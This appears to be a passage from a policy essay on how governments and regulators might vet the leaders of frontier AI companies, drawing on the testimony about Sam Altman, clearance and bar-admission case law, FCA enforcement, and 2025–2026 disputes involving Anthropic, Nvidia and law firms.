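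Before the dismissal, Sutskever had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors. It began by accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Lawyers questioned Sutskever about the memo under oath on 1 October 2025. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, a partial copy of which is posted on the forum LessWrong, shows how a long document can rest on few sources. Sutskever said that most or all of the screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer. Murati also gave him a claim about why Altman had left an earlier job, relaying a conversation with another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever did not check the claim with Lightcap. He said it had not occurred to him to speak to several people named in the memo.

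One section accused Altman of lying to Murati about a colleague's view on whether the GPT-4 Turbo model needed to go before an internal safety board. Sutskever had not asked the colleague and did not know whether the model had gone before that board. He testified that he had since learned the importance of firsthand knowledge, and that secondhand knowledge was "an invitation for further investigation." He had not changed his mind about the facts. He also described, from his own experience, Altman telling him and another researcher conflicting things about how the company would be run.

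### Testimony at the Musk trial

Elon Musk, another co-founder, had sued OpenAI, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of betraying the company's charitable purpose. Altman's honesty became a central subject of the three-week trial in Oakland, California, in April and May 2026. Musk's lawyer cited eight witnesses, including Musk, who said Altman had misled or lied to others, according to a Reuters report in The Standard.

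In a recorded deposition, Murati was asked whether she had thought Altman honest by the autumn of 2023. She paused for a long time and answered, "Not always." She said he had undermined her and set executives against one another. According to an AP report in Newsday (2026), Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed him, described a pattern of behaviour rather than a single cause, involving his "honesty and candor" and his resistance to the board's oversight. Sutskever, who had earlier said he regretted his part in the dismissal, confirmed what he had written in the memo.

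Altman testified that he believed he was "an honest and trustworthy businessperson". KEYT reported that he spoke of misunderstandings and said, "I was not trying to deceive the board." Joshua Achiam, an OpenAI official, said Altman had been honest in all their direct dealings. Taylor, who now chairs the board, said Altman had been forthright about his conflicts of interest. OpenAI's lead lawyer told reporters that Musk's side had resorted to "character assassination".

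The eight accusers amount to more than one independent source but fewer than eight. Toner said that Sutskever's approach to the directors was a starting point for the dismissal, and much of Sutskever's written evidence came from Murati. But Murati, Toner and Sutskever each also described their own dealings with Altman. The invented percentages in the table cannot be applied to Altman, because nobody knows how suspicious of him to be at the start or how much each accusation should count.

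Most of the witnesses had something to gain or lose. Musk owns a competing AI business, and OpenAI calls his lawsuit sour grapes. Sutskever has founded another AI company but still held a financial interest in OpenAI when he testified, so he could have lost money if his testimony hurt the company. He also thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Toner and her fellow director Tasha McCauley lost their board seats when Altman returned. On the other side, Achiam worked for OpenAI, and Taylor chaired a company that was preparing to sell shares to the public.

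Achiam's testimony does not contradict Murati's, since a person can be straightforward with one colleague and not with another. It is evidence against the broadest version of the charge, that Altman deceives everyone, but it is weak evidence about conversations Achiam wasn't part of.

The documents were only partly helpful. Murati had sent Altman written criticism in September 2022, so her dissatisfaction predated his dismissal, but the passages that Reuters quoted are about chaos and lack of focus rather than lying. Other records showed that he had billions of dollars invested in companies that worked with OpenAI. These investments are a reason to ask about conflicts of interest, but they don't prove that he concealed any. Altman said he had generally stepped aside from decisions where a conflict might arise.

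Some testimony sounded like evidence of misconduct but was only an opinion about assumed facts. David Schizer, a governance expert, told the court that a board could not accept a chief executive who skipped a safety review of GPT-4 Turbo and falsely said that none was required. Piedmont Exedra reported that he was assuming Musk's lawyer would prove those facts. Such an opinion shows how serious an allegation would be if true, but it doesn't make the allegation more likely to be true.

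### What the jury decided

On 18 May 2026, after about two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026) reported that she said a substantial amount of evidence supported the finding.

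The jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about timing and did not decide the allegations themselves, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* noted that they also did not decide OpenAI's argument that Musk's own conduct should count against him. Musk said he would appeal. For a vetting body, citing the verdict as proof of Altman's honesty would be the same mistake as citing the testimony as proof of his dishonesty.

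Even a ruling on the merits might have done little to help regulators judge Altman's candor. Musk claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. A jury could have believed everything Murati said and still rejected both claims because, as OpenAI argued, Musk's donations came without conditions. It could also have upheld them while thinking that Altman had been candid with his directors in 2023.

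### The same record under each vetting system

The next table supposes that each of the vetting systems covered the chief executive of OpenAI and that officials had only this public record.

| System | What officials could do | What they could not conclude |
|---|---|---|
| American security clearance | Investigate the testimony as a possible pattern of dishonesty; refuse if a doubt remained | That Altman lied, since a refusal can rest on doubt alone |
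| Nuclear reliability programme | Take him off sensitive decisions during an inquiry | That he is unfit, since temporary removal is not a finding |
| British approval for a new post | Consider the dismissal, the reinstatement and the review; demand more evidence; refuse if not satisfied | That the dismissal proves dishonesty or the reinstatement disproves it |
| British prohibition order | Open an investigation | That a ban is justified, without proof of specific conduct that would survive a challenge |
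| FINRA's list and the bad-actor rule | Nothing, because a board's dismissal and a verdict on lateness are not listed events | That he is honest, since passing means only that no listed event has occurred |

The clearance system and the British approval system could both reject him without deciding who was telling the truth. The British regulator could also count against him any damage the testimony did to his reputation, whether or not it was true. Under the American lists, he would pass without anyone reading the transcript. Only an attempt to ban him would force officials to settle on one account of events.

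To do that, they would need something like the Barclays letter: an exact statement, evidence that it was false and evidence that the speaker knew it was false. The accusation about GPT-4 Turbo is the easiest to check this way. OpenAI should have records of whether the safety board reviewed the model, the colleague can say what he told Altman, and messages may show what Altman then told Murati. A regulator with legal powers could also demand WilmerHale's full report and question the people Sutskever never asked. If the messages are gone, or the conversations took place only in person, officials would have to rely on what people remember of 2023. The result would then depend largely on whether their rules resolved doubt against Altman or required his accusers to prove their case.

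## What the person being judged is owed

Officials who have to choose between conflicting memories will sometimes choose wrongly, and the person they reject may lose a livelihood, a reputation and control of a company. Fair procedures give that person a chance to correct the mistake. They also help the regulator, because the accused often knows best which document or witness would disprove an allegation.

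### What a founder can lose

An engineer who fails to get a security clearance loses access to government secrets. He may also lose his job, but he can often find another that needs no clearance, and few people outside the office will hear about it. A founder who was judged unfit would no longer run a company she built and partly owns. If the regulator made her give up her votes as well as her position, she would also lose property, and she might have to sell shares just after the news had lowered their price.

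Officials can refuse someone a clearance because he has close relatives in a hostile country, without thinking any worse of him. But a regulator that rejects a founder for lack of integrity is telling lenders, customers and future employers that she is dishonest or breaks rules.

These are reasons to give a founder more procedural protection than a clearance applicant gets, but not to hold her to a lower standard of conduct. She can do more harm than the engineer and pay for better lawyers, so letting her prolong the procedure at will would put other people at risk.

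### Greene and the unseen accusers

The leading American case on secret accusers is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Greene v. McElroy* (1959). William Greene joined the Engineering and Research Corporation, a manufacturer with many military contracts, as a junior engineer in 1937 and rose to general manager. A military board revoked his clearances in 1951, but an appeal board cleared him for Secret work after a hearing in 1952. In April 1953 the Secretary of the Navy, without another hearing, told the company to keep him away from classified Navy projects. The company had no other work for him and dismissed him. He became a draftsman for an architectural firm, and his pay fell from $18,000 a year to $4,400.

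Most of the allegations concerned the years from 1942 to 1947, when Greene was married to a woman whom officials considered a Communist. He had met Soviet embassy staff, and his fellow executives said this was to sell the company's products. He had also gone to a dinner held by an alleged Communist front, as had several Supreme Court justices. At a hearing in 1954, board members read out remarks by unnamed informants, some apparently old friends of his. One board member asked a witness whether any beds in Greene's house lacked mattresses. Greene could not question the informants. Boards of this kind normally did not meet them either, and relied on an investigator's summary.

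Chief Justice Earl Warren wrote that when the government seriously injures someone on the basis of disputed facts, it must disclose its evidence so that the person can show it is untrue. He thought this especially important for testimony, since witnesses may remember badly or lie out of malice or jealousy. But the Court ruled only that neither Congress nor the President had explicitly authorised a programme under which people could lose their jobs without confronting their accusers. It did not decide whether the Constitution would allow one. Greene won, but in 1964, eleven years after losing his job, he was back before the Court in *Greene v. United States*.

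### How little courts review a clearance

Thomas Egan was a labourer at a naval base that repaired nuclear-armed submarines. In 1983 the Navy refused him a security clearance because of convictions for assault and for possessing a gun as a felon, two earlier gun convictions that he had not disclosed, and past drinking. Egan replied that he had paid his debt to society, had misunderstood the form and had not had a drinking problem for three years. The Navy fired him, and he asked the board that hears federal employees' appeals to decide whether the refusal was justified.

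The U.S. Supreme Court held, five to three, in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988) that the board could not do this. It could check whether the job required a clearance, whether the Navy had refused one, whether the Navy had followed the right procedures, and whether the Navy could have moved Egan to another post. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote for the majority that nobody has a "right" to a clearance. He described a clearance decision as a prediction about who will protect secrets, not a judgement of character, and said outsiders lack the expertise to second-guess it.

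Justice Byron White objected that an employee could now lose a job over a false allegation without a hearing on whether it was true. He thought the appeals board could have protected any secrets by inspecting documents in private, as courts already did.

Officials have since relied on the case for much broader claims of presidential power, but Fisher (2009), in *Judicial Interpretations of Egan*, a study for the Law Library of Congress, argues that it began as a question about what Congress intended in a statute. *Security Clearance Denials and Constitutional Rights*, from the Federation of American Scientists, describes recurring confusion over whether courts can step in when an agency refuses a clearance for an unconstitutional reason, such as discrimination. The majority opinion left Congress room to act, saying that courts defer to the executive in such matters "unless Congress specifically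 has provided otherwise".

Rejected applicants do get an explanation and an appeal inside the government. Executive Order 12968 (Federal Register, 1995) requires agencies to give reasons in as much detail as national security permits. On request, agencies must also provide, within 30 days, any documents behind the decision that freedom-of-information or privacy law would let the person have. The person may hire a lawyer, reply in writing, and appear before an official from outside the investigating body. An appeal goes to a panel of at least three people, two of them from outside the security field.

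A person can lose these protections when they most need them. If the head of an agency or the principal deputy certifies that providing a procedure would damage national security by revealing classified information, the person does not get that procedure, and nobody can challenge the certificate. Although a separate order from 1960 gives contractors' employees a limited chance to question witnesses, this order does not list cross-examination among its procedures. It also "creates no procedural or substantive rights", so a founder might get little help from a court if an agency skipped a step.

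### Entry to a profession

American courts have protected would-be lawyers much better. In 1953 New Mexico's bar examiners refused to let Rudolph Schware take the bar exam because he had used false names, had several arrests on his record and had belonged to the Communist Party until 1940. He had used an Italian name in the 1930s to get work from employers who discriminated against Jews, and he never stood trial for any of the alleged offences. In *Schware v. Board of Bar Examiners* (1957), the Supreme Court ruled that a state cannot exclude someone from the practice of law "or from any other occupation" unfairly or for invalid reasons, and that any requirement must have a rational connection with fitness for the work.

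New Mexico argued that the facts together justified rejecting Schware, even if none did alone. The Court disagreed. Several pieces of weak evidence make a stronger case only if each one suggests bad character, and using an alias to get past antisemitic employers doesn't.

In *Willner v. Committee on Character and Fitness* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held that New York had to give a rejected bar applicant notice of the grounds and a hearing. Willner had passed the state's bar examination in 1936, but a committee of lawyers refused to vouch for his character. The committee never told him its reasons or let him question the two other lawyers who had complained about him. A dissenting justice pointed out that Willner had left several lawsuits off his form and had waited until 1954 to ask to confront his accusers.

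Justice Arthur Goldberg's concurring opinion is the most useful part of the case for a regulator. He wrote that if the evidence consists of undisputed documents or facts the applicant admits, it is enough to let the applicant see it and explain. If the decision depends on the word of a particular person whose honesty the applicant disputes, the applicant should be able to cross-examine that person.

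Applicants also have duties. In 1961 the U.S. Supreme Court let Illinois exclude George Anastaplo, a university instructor who had refused to tell its bar committee whether he was a Communist. An AI regulator could presumably turn away a founder who refused to answer questions about safety tests, which are much more clearly related to the job.

### Which line an AI licence would follow

A law that required a licence to run a frontier AI company would probably fall under the bar cases, because running a company is an occupation. A founder who applies for a licence is not asking to see the government's secrets, and the model weights belong to her company. Testing integrity also means judging character, which Blackmun said clearance officials don't do. The argument is strongest against a state such as New York, because *Egan* rests largely on the President's powers as commander in chief, which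 no state agency has.

The federal government would reply that unreleased weights can be as dangerous as military secrets, so security officials should make the final decision about who controls them. Congress could strengthen that argument by classifying the weights, as American law already does with nuclear weapons designs, or by requiring a clearance for the job. The founder would then be in nearly the same position as Greene, who worked for a private company and lost his profession. Congress would have to explicitly authorise any use of secret accusers, and a court might have to answer the constitutional question that Warren avoided.

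The government could also argue that a founder who loses one company has not lost her occupation. In another case from 1961, the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a naval commander to bar a cook, Rachel Brawner, from the weapons factory where she worked, since she could still cook elsewhere. An order removing a founder from one AI company might look similar. A ban from every frontier developer would be closer to what happened to Greene, because only a handful of these companies exist. Nobody can be sure how judges would rule, so a careful legislature would write the procedures from the bar cases into the statute rather than wait for a lawsuit.

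### The British route and Markos Markou

British financial regulators follow a longer procedure before they ban anyone. The FCA first sends a warning notice setting out its case. The person can reply to the Regulatory Decisions Committee, a part of the FCA whose members did not investigate the case. The FCA must generally show the person the evidence it relies on and any that might undermine its decision. If the committee still favours a ban, the FCA issues a decision notice. The person can then take the case to the Upper Tribunal, which hears all the evidence afresh and works out what the FCA should do. After that, the Court of Appeal can correct legal errors and findings that no reasonable tribunal could have made.

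Markos Markou went through every stage. He was the chief executive, only director and only shareholder of a small mortgage broker that used two self-employed advisers. The dates come from the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Markos Markou v The Financial Conduct Authority* (2024) and from the FCA.

| Date | Stage | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | Warning notice | Markou learns the case against him |
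| January 2021 | Decision notice | Ban and a £25,000 fine |
| April 2023 | Upper Tribunal | No lack of integrity, no fine; FCA must reconsider |
| December 2024 | Court of Appeal | Ban upheld, fine cut to £10,000 |
| July 2025 | Final notice, after the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal | Ban takes effect |

Markou had adopted a policy against mortgage fraud and told the FCA about it. The policy required him to review every mortgage application, but he reviewed between 5 and 10 per cent. The firm's professional insurance lapsed in May 2017, but the firm went on arranging mortgages. He later told a tribunal, without checking the firm's records, that it had stopped trading.

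The Upper Tribunal listened to Markou for several days and concluded that he had made honest mistakes. It considered his flexible use of the policy reasonable for a small business. The FCA called the decision "incorrect and irrational".

The Court of Appeal accepted most of the tribunal's account of events but judged them differently. It thought the tribunal had made a basic mistake about when Markou knew the firm was uninsured. It also held that the tribunal should have compared his conduct with his own policy, not with what other brokers did, since he had chosen the policy and could have changed it. Under this reasoning, a founder who promised to test every model before release and tested one in ten would gain little by showing that her competitors tested none.

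The judges did not simply replace the tribunal's opinions with their own. They left alone its rejection of claims that Markou had trained and supervised his advisers badly, partly because documents had shown that the advisers' memories were unreliable. Still, on much the same evidence, a committee decided that he lacked integrity, a tribunal disagreed, and a court reached the same conclusion as the committee. A single official deciding such a case with no appeal could easily have gone either way.

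The tribunal has also prevented bans. Thomas Seiler and Louise Whitestone successfully challenged prohibition orders against them, and the tribunal ordered the FCA to pay some of their legal costs, according to A&O Shearman's *Unreasonable FCA investigation* (2024). Their case concerned dealings at the bank Julius Baer in 2010 and 2011. The Court of Appeal upheld the costs order only in July 2024 (Mishcon de Reya's *FCA loses appeal of Upper Tribunal costs order* (2024)).

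### Secret evidence and its substitutes

An AI regulator would sometimes have good reasons to withhold evidence from a founder, even though she can't answer an accusation she hasn't heard. An intelligence service may have intercepted her calls, or an engineer may fear being fired for reporting her.

A summary can help, depending on how much detail it gives. Suppose an informant says that the founder offered unreleased model weights to a foreign official in Abu Dhabi on 4 March. If the regulator tells her only that it has information about improper foreign contacts, she can only deny it. If it gives the date and place, she may be able to prove that she was in California. But if only three people were in the room, those details could also identify the informant.

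Another substitute is a lawyer with a security clearance who sees the secret material and argues for the person in a closed hearing. British courts use such lawyers, called special advocates, in some immigration and terrorism cases. A special advocate generally can't discuss the case with the person after seeing the evidence, and so may never learn that the person has an alibi. Partly for this reason, Britain's highest court ruled in 2009 that terrorism suspects under control orders must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions.

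A judge can also inspect the evidence in private, as White suggested. The judge can tell whether a document says what officials claim, but will find it harder to notice an informant's grudge if nobody in the room knows the informant.

Goldberg's distinction can help avoid some of these problems. A whistleblower can tell the regulator where to look, and the regulator can then demand the test logs and messages. If these records prove the case, the regulator can show them to the founder and keep the whistleblower's name secret, because the outcome no longer depends on whether the whistleblower is honest. The founder may still guess the name. An accusation about a private conversation that left no record can't be handled this way.

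### Delay and confidentiality

Delay hurt Greene because he had already lost his job, but it can help someone who keeps theirs during an appeal. The ban on Markou, who ran a small brokerage, took effect five years after the warning notice and almost eight years after the last of the trading at issue. A billionaire founder of an AI company could probably draw out a case for longer, and would remain in charge of the company meanwhile.

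Keeping an inquiry private protects the people it clears. Bar committees have generally avoided publicity for this reason, and New Jersey held its hearings in private while keeping a full transcript. The FCA published its decision notice against Markou in 2021, so anyone could read the allegations two years before the tribunal rejected them. A regulator could keep an AI inquiry private until it restricted someone's powers, at which point a listed company would probably have to tell investors. But privacy makes it harder for the public to notice if a regulator treats powerful founders gently, so the regulator should publish its reasons once a case is over, leaving out real secrets.

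### California's rules on background reports

Privacy law affects checks that companies make themselves. Khawam and Schnabel, in Just Security, discuss California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, which matters because most frontier AI companies are headquartered there. The Act requires an employer that uses an outside firm's investigative report on someone to disclose in writing what the inquiry will cover, get the person's written permission, and let them request a copy.

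Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He argued that a job candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment. A spy could use one to find out what had aroused suspicion and hide it better next time.

The law protects innocent people from investigators' mistakes, such as confusing two researchers with the same name or mistaking a cousin's business for the candidate's. A candidate who never sees the report can't correct it, and the same error may follow them to their next employer. Foreign-born researchers would be especially at risk, because investigators are more likely to misread names and records from countries they don't know well.

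Khawam and Schnabel would avoid the state's procedures by relying on recommendations from federal agencies or by having Congress override the procedures for a few defined roles. If an agency gave only a recommendation, a rejected engineer would face unseen accusers, as Greene did, unless the engineer could challenge it before someone who had read the file. If Congress narrowed the law, it could let companies withhold only the counterintelligence part of a report and still disclose ordinary facts such as employers, debts and court records, where mistakes are easiest to correct.

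The Act would matter less for vetting founders. Khawam and Schnabel describe it as covering reports that employers commission. It would therefore apply if a board hired a firm to investigate a prospective chief executive, but probably not to a regulator's own inquiry.

### A minimum set of safeguards

The following set borrows mostly from the British route and the bar cases. The times are rough guesses.

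| Safeguard | Cost in speed | Cost in secrecy |
|---|---|---|
| Written notice of each specific allegation | Two to four weeks | Founder learns what investigators know |
| Access to the evidence, including any that helps her | One to two months | May expose sources, unless a detailed summary will do |
| A hearing with a lawyer, and cross-examination where one person's word decides the case | One to two months | That witness loses anonymity |
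| Written reasons from people who did not investigate | A few weeks | Some reasons may have to stay in a secret annex |
| A cleared advocate and a judge for any evidence that stays secret | Little, if a panel of advocates already exists | A few more people learn the secret |
| A full rehearing by an independent tribunal, with a deadline | About six months | Judges and their staff see the file |

The whole process would take about a year, so the regulator would need an interim power like the nuclear programmes' temporary removal. It could immediately suspend a founder's authority over releases and model weights, but it would have to give written reasons, and the founder would get a hearing before a judge within two weeks. The suspension should end after a few months unless the judge renews it. Otherwise, officials could use it to ban a founder without ever having to prove their case.

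The regulator should also never permanently exclude someone on evidence whose substance she hasn't heard. This rule would occasionally leave a dangerous founder in charge, when the only proof came from a source that an intelligence service refused to risk. Officials could still limit the danger by requiring every frontier AI company to have two people authorize any transfer of model weights, which they could do without judging her character.

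## Who decides, and how vetting can be abused

The rights to notice, a hearing and an appeal help a founder most when the officials deciding the case want to get it right, but some officials will have other aims. Anyone who can declare a founder unfit has power over the founder's company, and can use that power without making the declaration, for example by threatening to make it.

Suppose a founder owns voting shares worth $5 billion, and a finding of unfitness would halve their value. An official asks the company to drop a restriction on how the police may use its models. If the founder thinks refusing would raise the chance of that finding by just 4 percentage points, refusing has an expected cost of $100 million (0.04 × $2.5 billion). The official can make the request in a friendly phone call, leaving no record in the file for a judge to review later.

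Officials can abuse vetting by punishing critics or excusing favourites. Favouritism is harder to discover because critics usually complain when they are punished, while favourites have no reason to.

### The Oppenheimer hearing

J. Robert Oppenheimer led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. He later advised the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American nuclear programme, and in 1949 he and his fellow advisers opposed a crash effort to build a hydrogen bomb. The commission suspended his security clearance in December 1953. One of its charges concerned his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, but most concerned Communist friends and relatives, whom officials had largely known about when they cleared him in 1947.

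The file also included a lie that Oppenheimer admitted at the hearing. In 1943 he had given security officers a false account of how a friend had sounded him out about passing information to the Soviet Union.

Oppenheimer had formal protections, including written charges and lawyers who could call witnesses during nearly four weeks of hearings before a panel of three. But Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman and an opponent of Oppenheimer on nuclear policy, helped choose both the panel and the lawyer who presented the case against Oppenheimer. The FBI listened to Oppenheimer's conversations with his own lawyers and passed reports to Strauss. The panel studied the FBI's file before the hearing began, but Oppenheimer's lawyers had no clearances and could not see the classified documents in it.

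The panel found Oppenheimer loyal but recommended, by two to one, against restoring his clearance. On 29 June 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission (1954) announced that it had voted four to one to deny him access to restricted data, with Strauss in the majority. Oppenheimer's contract as an adviser was due to expire the next day, and his clearance with it. By denying him access, the Commission therefore protected few secrets, but it told the public that he could not be trusted.

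In December 2022, 55 years after Oppenheimer's death, Secretary of Energy Jennifer Granholm vacated the decision. She wrote in her order that the commission had broken its own rules and that its leaders had wanted to discredit him in debates over nuclear weapons. She objected to the process, so her order leaves open whether an impartial panel would have cleared him. Like Oppenheimer, an AI founder could easily have unwelcome opinions about government policy and an old lie on the record. An official who wanted to punish the founder for those opinions could give the lie as the reason.

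### Clearances taken from lawyers and former officials

In 2025 President Donald Trump stripped many of his critics of their security clearances. They included about fifty former intelligence officials who had signed a letter during the 2020 election campaign, and Chris Krebs, a former head of the government's cybersecurity agency who had vouched for that election's security. Trump also suspended the clearances of Krebs's colleagues at SentinelOne, a security company where Krebs was an executive. Krebs resigned a week later. Although the President had no say over who worked at SentinelOne, he could use clearances to put pressure on the company for employing Krebs.

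Trump issued similar orders against the law firms Perkins Coie, WilmerHale, Jenner & Block and Susman Godfrey. WilmerHale had conducted OpenAI's review of Sam Altman's dismissal. The orders sought to suspend the lawyers' clearances, limit their access to federal buildings and make government contractors disclose whether they had hired the firms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court allows DOJ to proceed with appeal over law firm executive orders*. In a court filing described in Bloomberg Government's *Trump-Targeted Law Firms Fight DOJ Bid to Revive Orders* (2026), WilmerHale called the order against it retaliation for representing clients and causes that the President dislikes.

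Four federal judges ruled for the law firms and issued injunctions, according to WLF (2026), a legal group that filed a brief in the case. The government told the appeals court on 2 March 2026 that it would drop its appeals, then changed its mind. The court heard the four cases on 14 May, together with the case of Mark Zaid, a Washington lawyer. TheNigeriaLawyer's *Trump administration loses bid to delay appeals over law firm executive orders* reports that a lower court had barred the administration from taking away his security clearance.

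Paul Clement, who argued for the firms, told the judges about a Perkins Coie lawyer who received a clearance in February 2025 after an exhaustive individual review. The lawyer soon lost it, as did everyone else at the firm, including people about to serve as military reserve officers, The Texas Lawbook reported. Nobody had reconsidered the lawyer's own record under the thirteen guidelines.

The government's lawyer replied that courts cannot review a president's decision to revoke a clearance for any reason, including race or religion, according to *DOJ Asserts Broad Power In BigLaw Executive Order Appeal* (Foretek, 2026). That claim goes well beyond *Egan*, the 1988 ruling that sharply limited an appeals board's review of clearance decisions. The judges asked why the government sometimes spoke of national security and sometimes of the "national interest", as Bloomberg Government's *Trump’s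 Law Firm Targeting Over Security Queried by Judges* reported. The difference matters because a president could plausibly say that almost any opponent harms the national interest.

If courts accept the government's argument, a law that required AI leaders to hold security clearances would give the president an unreviewable veto over who runs the companies. The thirteen guidelines and the right to an internal appeal would protect those leaders only as long as the president chose to respect them.

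Courts have been more willing to protect fired employees' access to an appeal. The CIA and the intelligence director's office fired some officers over past assignments to diversity and accessibility work. In July 2026 a divided Fourth Circuit panel upheld an order that the agencies let them appeal, according to Law360's *4th Circ. Says Fired CIA Officers Must Be Allowed To Appeal*.

### Pressure on Anthropic without a finding about anyone

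The American government can already put strong pressure on an AI company without having to judge its leaders. In early 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Officials said the armed forces must be free to use what they buy for any lawful purpose.

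Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts. In March, a federal judge in California granted a preliminary injunction, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public criticism. In September, a divided appeals court in Washington, hearing a challenge under a different statute, ruled that the Pentagon was justified in citing national security to exclude Claude from its supply chain, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*.

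The export-control order of 12 June, issued between the two rulings, shut down Anthropic's most advanced models for nineteen days. Sexton (2026), in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, says that no systematic evaluation preceded the order. Another company had found a way round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 model and alerted officials who had not taken part in the earlier safety tests. Sexton cites a Wall Street Journal report that traced the order to talks between officials and the chief executive of Amazon, Anthropic's largest outside shareholder.

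Sexton points out that officials treated OpenAI's GPT-5.5 very differently, though it had similar abilities. He asks, without claiming to know, whether they were predisposed to punish Anthropic after its quarrel with the Pentagon. The administration lifted the order without explaining why or saying what had made the model safe, so outsiders cannot tell whether the order was a justified precaution or the result of a grudge.

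No official found that anyone at Anthropic was dishonest or disloyal. With the power to vet the company's leaders, the government could also have responded to the dispute by questioning the chief executive's fitness and waiting for a more accommodating successor. An official risks little by opening a confidential inquiry into one person, whereas shutting down a model draws complaints from thousands of angry customers.

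### Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia

Officials who vet AI leaders could use the process to punish people who disagree with them. In 1954, the US Atomic Energy Commission revoked J. Robert Oppenheimer's security clearance after he had opposed a crash program to build the hydrogen bomb. The Department of Energy vacated that decision in 2022, finding that the commission had violated its own rules. To reduce this risk, a regulator could publish its criteria, show candidates the evidence against them where security allows, and let them appeal to an independent body.

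A few days later the board's chairman, Harvey Jones, said that the directors did not intend to bring Huang back. On 23 November they voted unanimously to reinstate him. In a statement quoted in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* (Nolan, 2026), the company said the board had "received input from senior levels of the United States government" and was confident on that basis that his return posed no national security risk. The statement did not name the officials or describe what they had examined.

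*How Trump, Vance and a war room brought Jensen Huang back* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times account that Vice President JD Vance worked to get Nvidia's board an assurance that the administration did not regard Huang as a security threat and a statement that he was not facing criminal charges. Trump said he had first checked with the attorney general and the intelligence chief. *Huang told lawmakers Vance urged Nvidia board to reinstate him* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Trump told CNBC he had been "represented at the board" and had spoken to it "directly and indirectly". He also said that the fall in Nvidia's share price had made the directors easier to convince.

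Trump said the board had asked him for the national security assurance (Stanciuc (2026), *Trump says he spoke to Nvidia’s board before Jensen Huang’s return*). The request was reasonable because directors cannot read intelligence files. The assurance also protected them. A governance expert quoted in *Trump’s 'assurance' to Nvidia’s board over national security* (Rogelberg, 2026) thought Huang's return became inevitable once the board was no longer "legally vulnerable". The Wall Street Journal described the lobbying as an unprecedented attempt by a president to bend a company's board to his will (reproduced in Political Wire (2026), *The Frantic White House Push to Get Jensen Huang Back*).

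Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he had never had any indication that the woman might be linked to Chinese intelligence, and that he did not believe Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, according to CBS News' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies at public Senate hearing*. He acknowledged that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said the company had complied with export controls. A Justice Department official told Newsweek that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia.

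Huang told senators that he "did not volunteer" his affairs to the board, and that the board had not asked him directly about them until recently. Senator Pete Ricketts said he did not believe any of it and called for subpoenas to the directors (Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*). The board had already said it was satisfied with Huang's candour.

Accounts of the Vice President's role differ slightly, though both could be true. Huang told the Senate that Vance had offered to make officials available to reassure the board. Two days earlier, after a closed House interview of Huang, Representative Ro Khanna said Huang had described Vance telephoning the board to persuade it. Khanna also said that somebody at the White House had asked Huang to contribute to the President's new ballroom, and that Huang did so while the administration was reviewing its chip export policy. Khanna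 relayed that the two matters were unconnected. A request like that would look worse if it came from an official with power over Huang's job.

The government's assurance worked like a favourable vetting decision, though it followed none of the usual steps. A clearance adjudicator must resolve doubts against the applicant, and would treat a long relationship with a suspected foreign agent as a serious concern even if the applicant had broken no law. In his public statements, Trump relied instead on a lack of evidence of unlawful conduct, which is a much easier standard to meet. Whether such evidence is found also depends on how hard anyone looks. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Huang whether anyone in the federal government had questioned him about chip smuggling, and he answered, "Not that I recall."

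The assurance may still have been correct, since intelligence officials may have known enough to clear Huang without speaking to him and could hardly have published what they knew. But the President had told the public that he wanted Huang back for the sake of the company and the country, so he was both an advocate for the appointment and the source of the finding that allowed it. Nvidia had set up a board committee on national security and export controls shortly before Huang returned, and it said that its own investigation would continue (Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*), though that investigation will report to directors who have already reinstated him.

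### An ambassador announced before his vetting

An inquiry can also be hard to fail if it starts after the appointment has been announced. On 20 December 2024 Britain's prime minister, Keir Starmer, announced that Peter Mandelson, a former cabinet minister, would be ambassador to the United States. In a letter to MPs in September 2025, the Foreign Secretary and her department's top official said that the Cabinet Office had done background checks before the announcement and that nobody had asked the Foreign Office to contribute. The Foreign Office began security vetting once the appointment was public, and granted Mandelson's clearance before he took up the post in February 2025.

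Starmer dismissed him that September, after emails to Jeffrey Epstein were published. The government said the emails showed a deeper friendship than it had known about. Mandelson has said he regrets the friendship and never saw any wrongdoing.

An official who refused clearance after the announcement would have embarrassed the prime minister and offended an ally that had already been told to expect Mandelson. A regulator of AI companies would face similar pressure if it began its inquiry after a company had announced a new chief executive and the share price had moved. British banking rules avoid much of this pressure by requiring approval before the candidate starts, and a bank can make its announcement conditional on that approval. Huang's case was harder because he had run Nvidia for over thirty years and investors had just seen what his absence cost.

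### Dismissals at OpenAI and the vetting of staff

Companies can misuse judgements about trust as easily as governments can. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". The company said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also said the dismissals were not about safety concerns or speaking out, the Associated Press reported.

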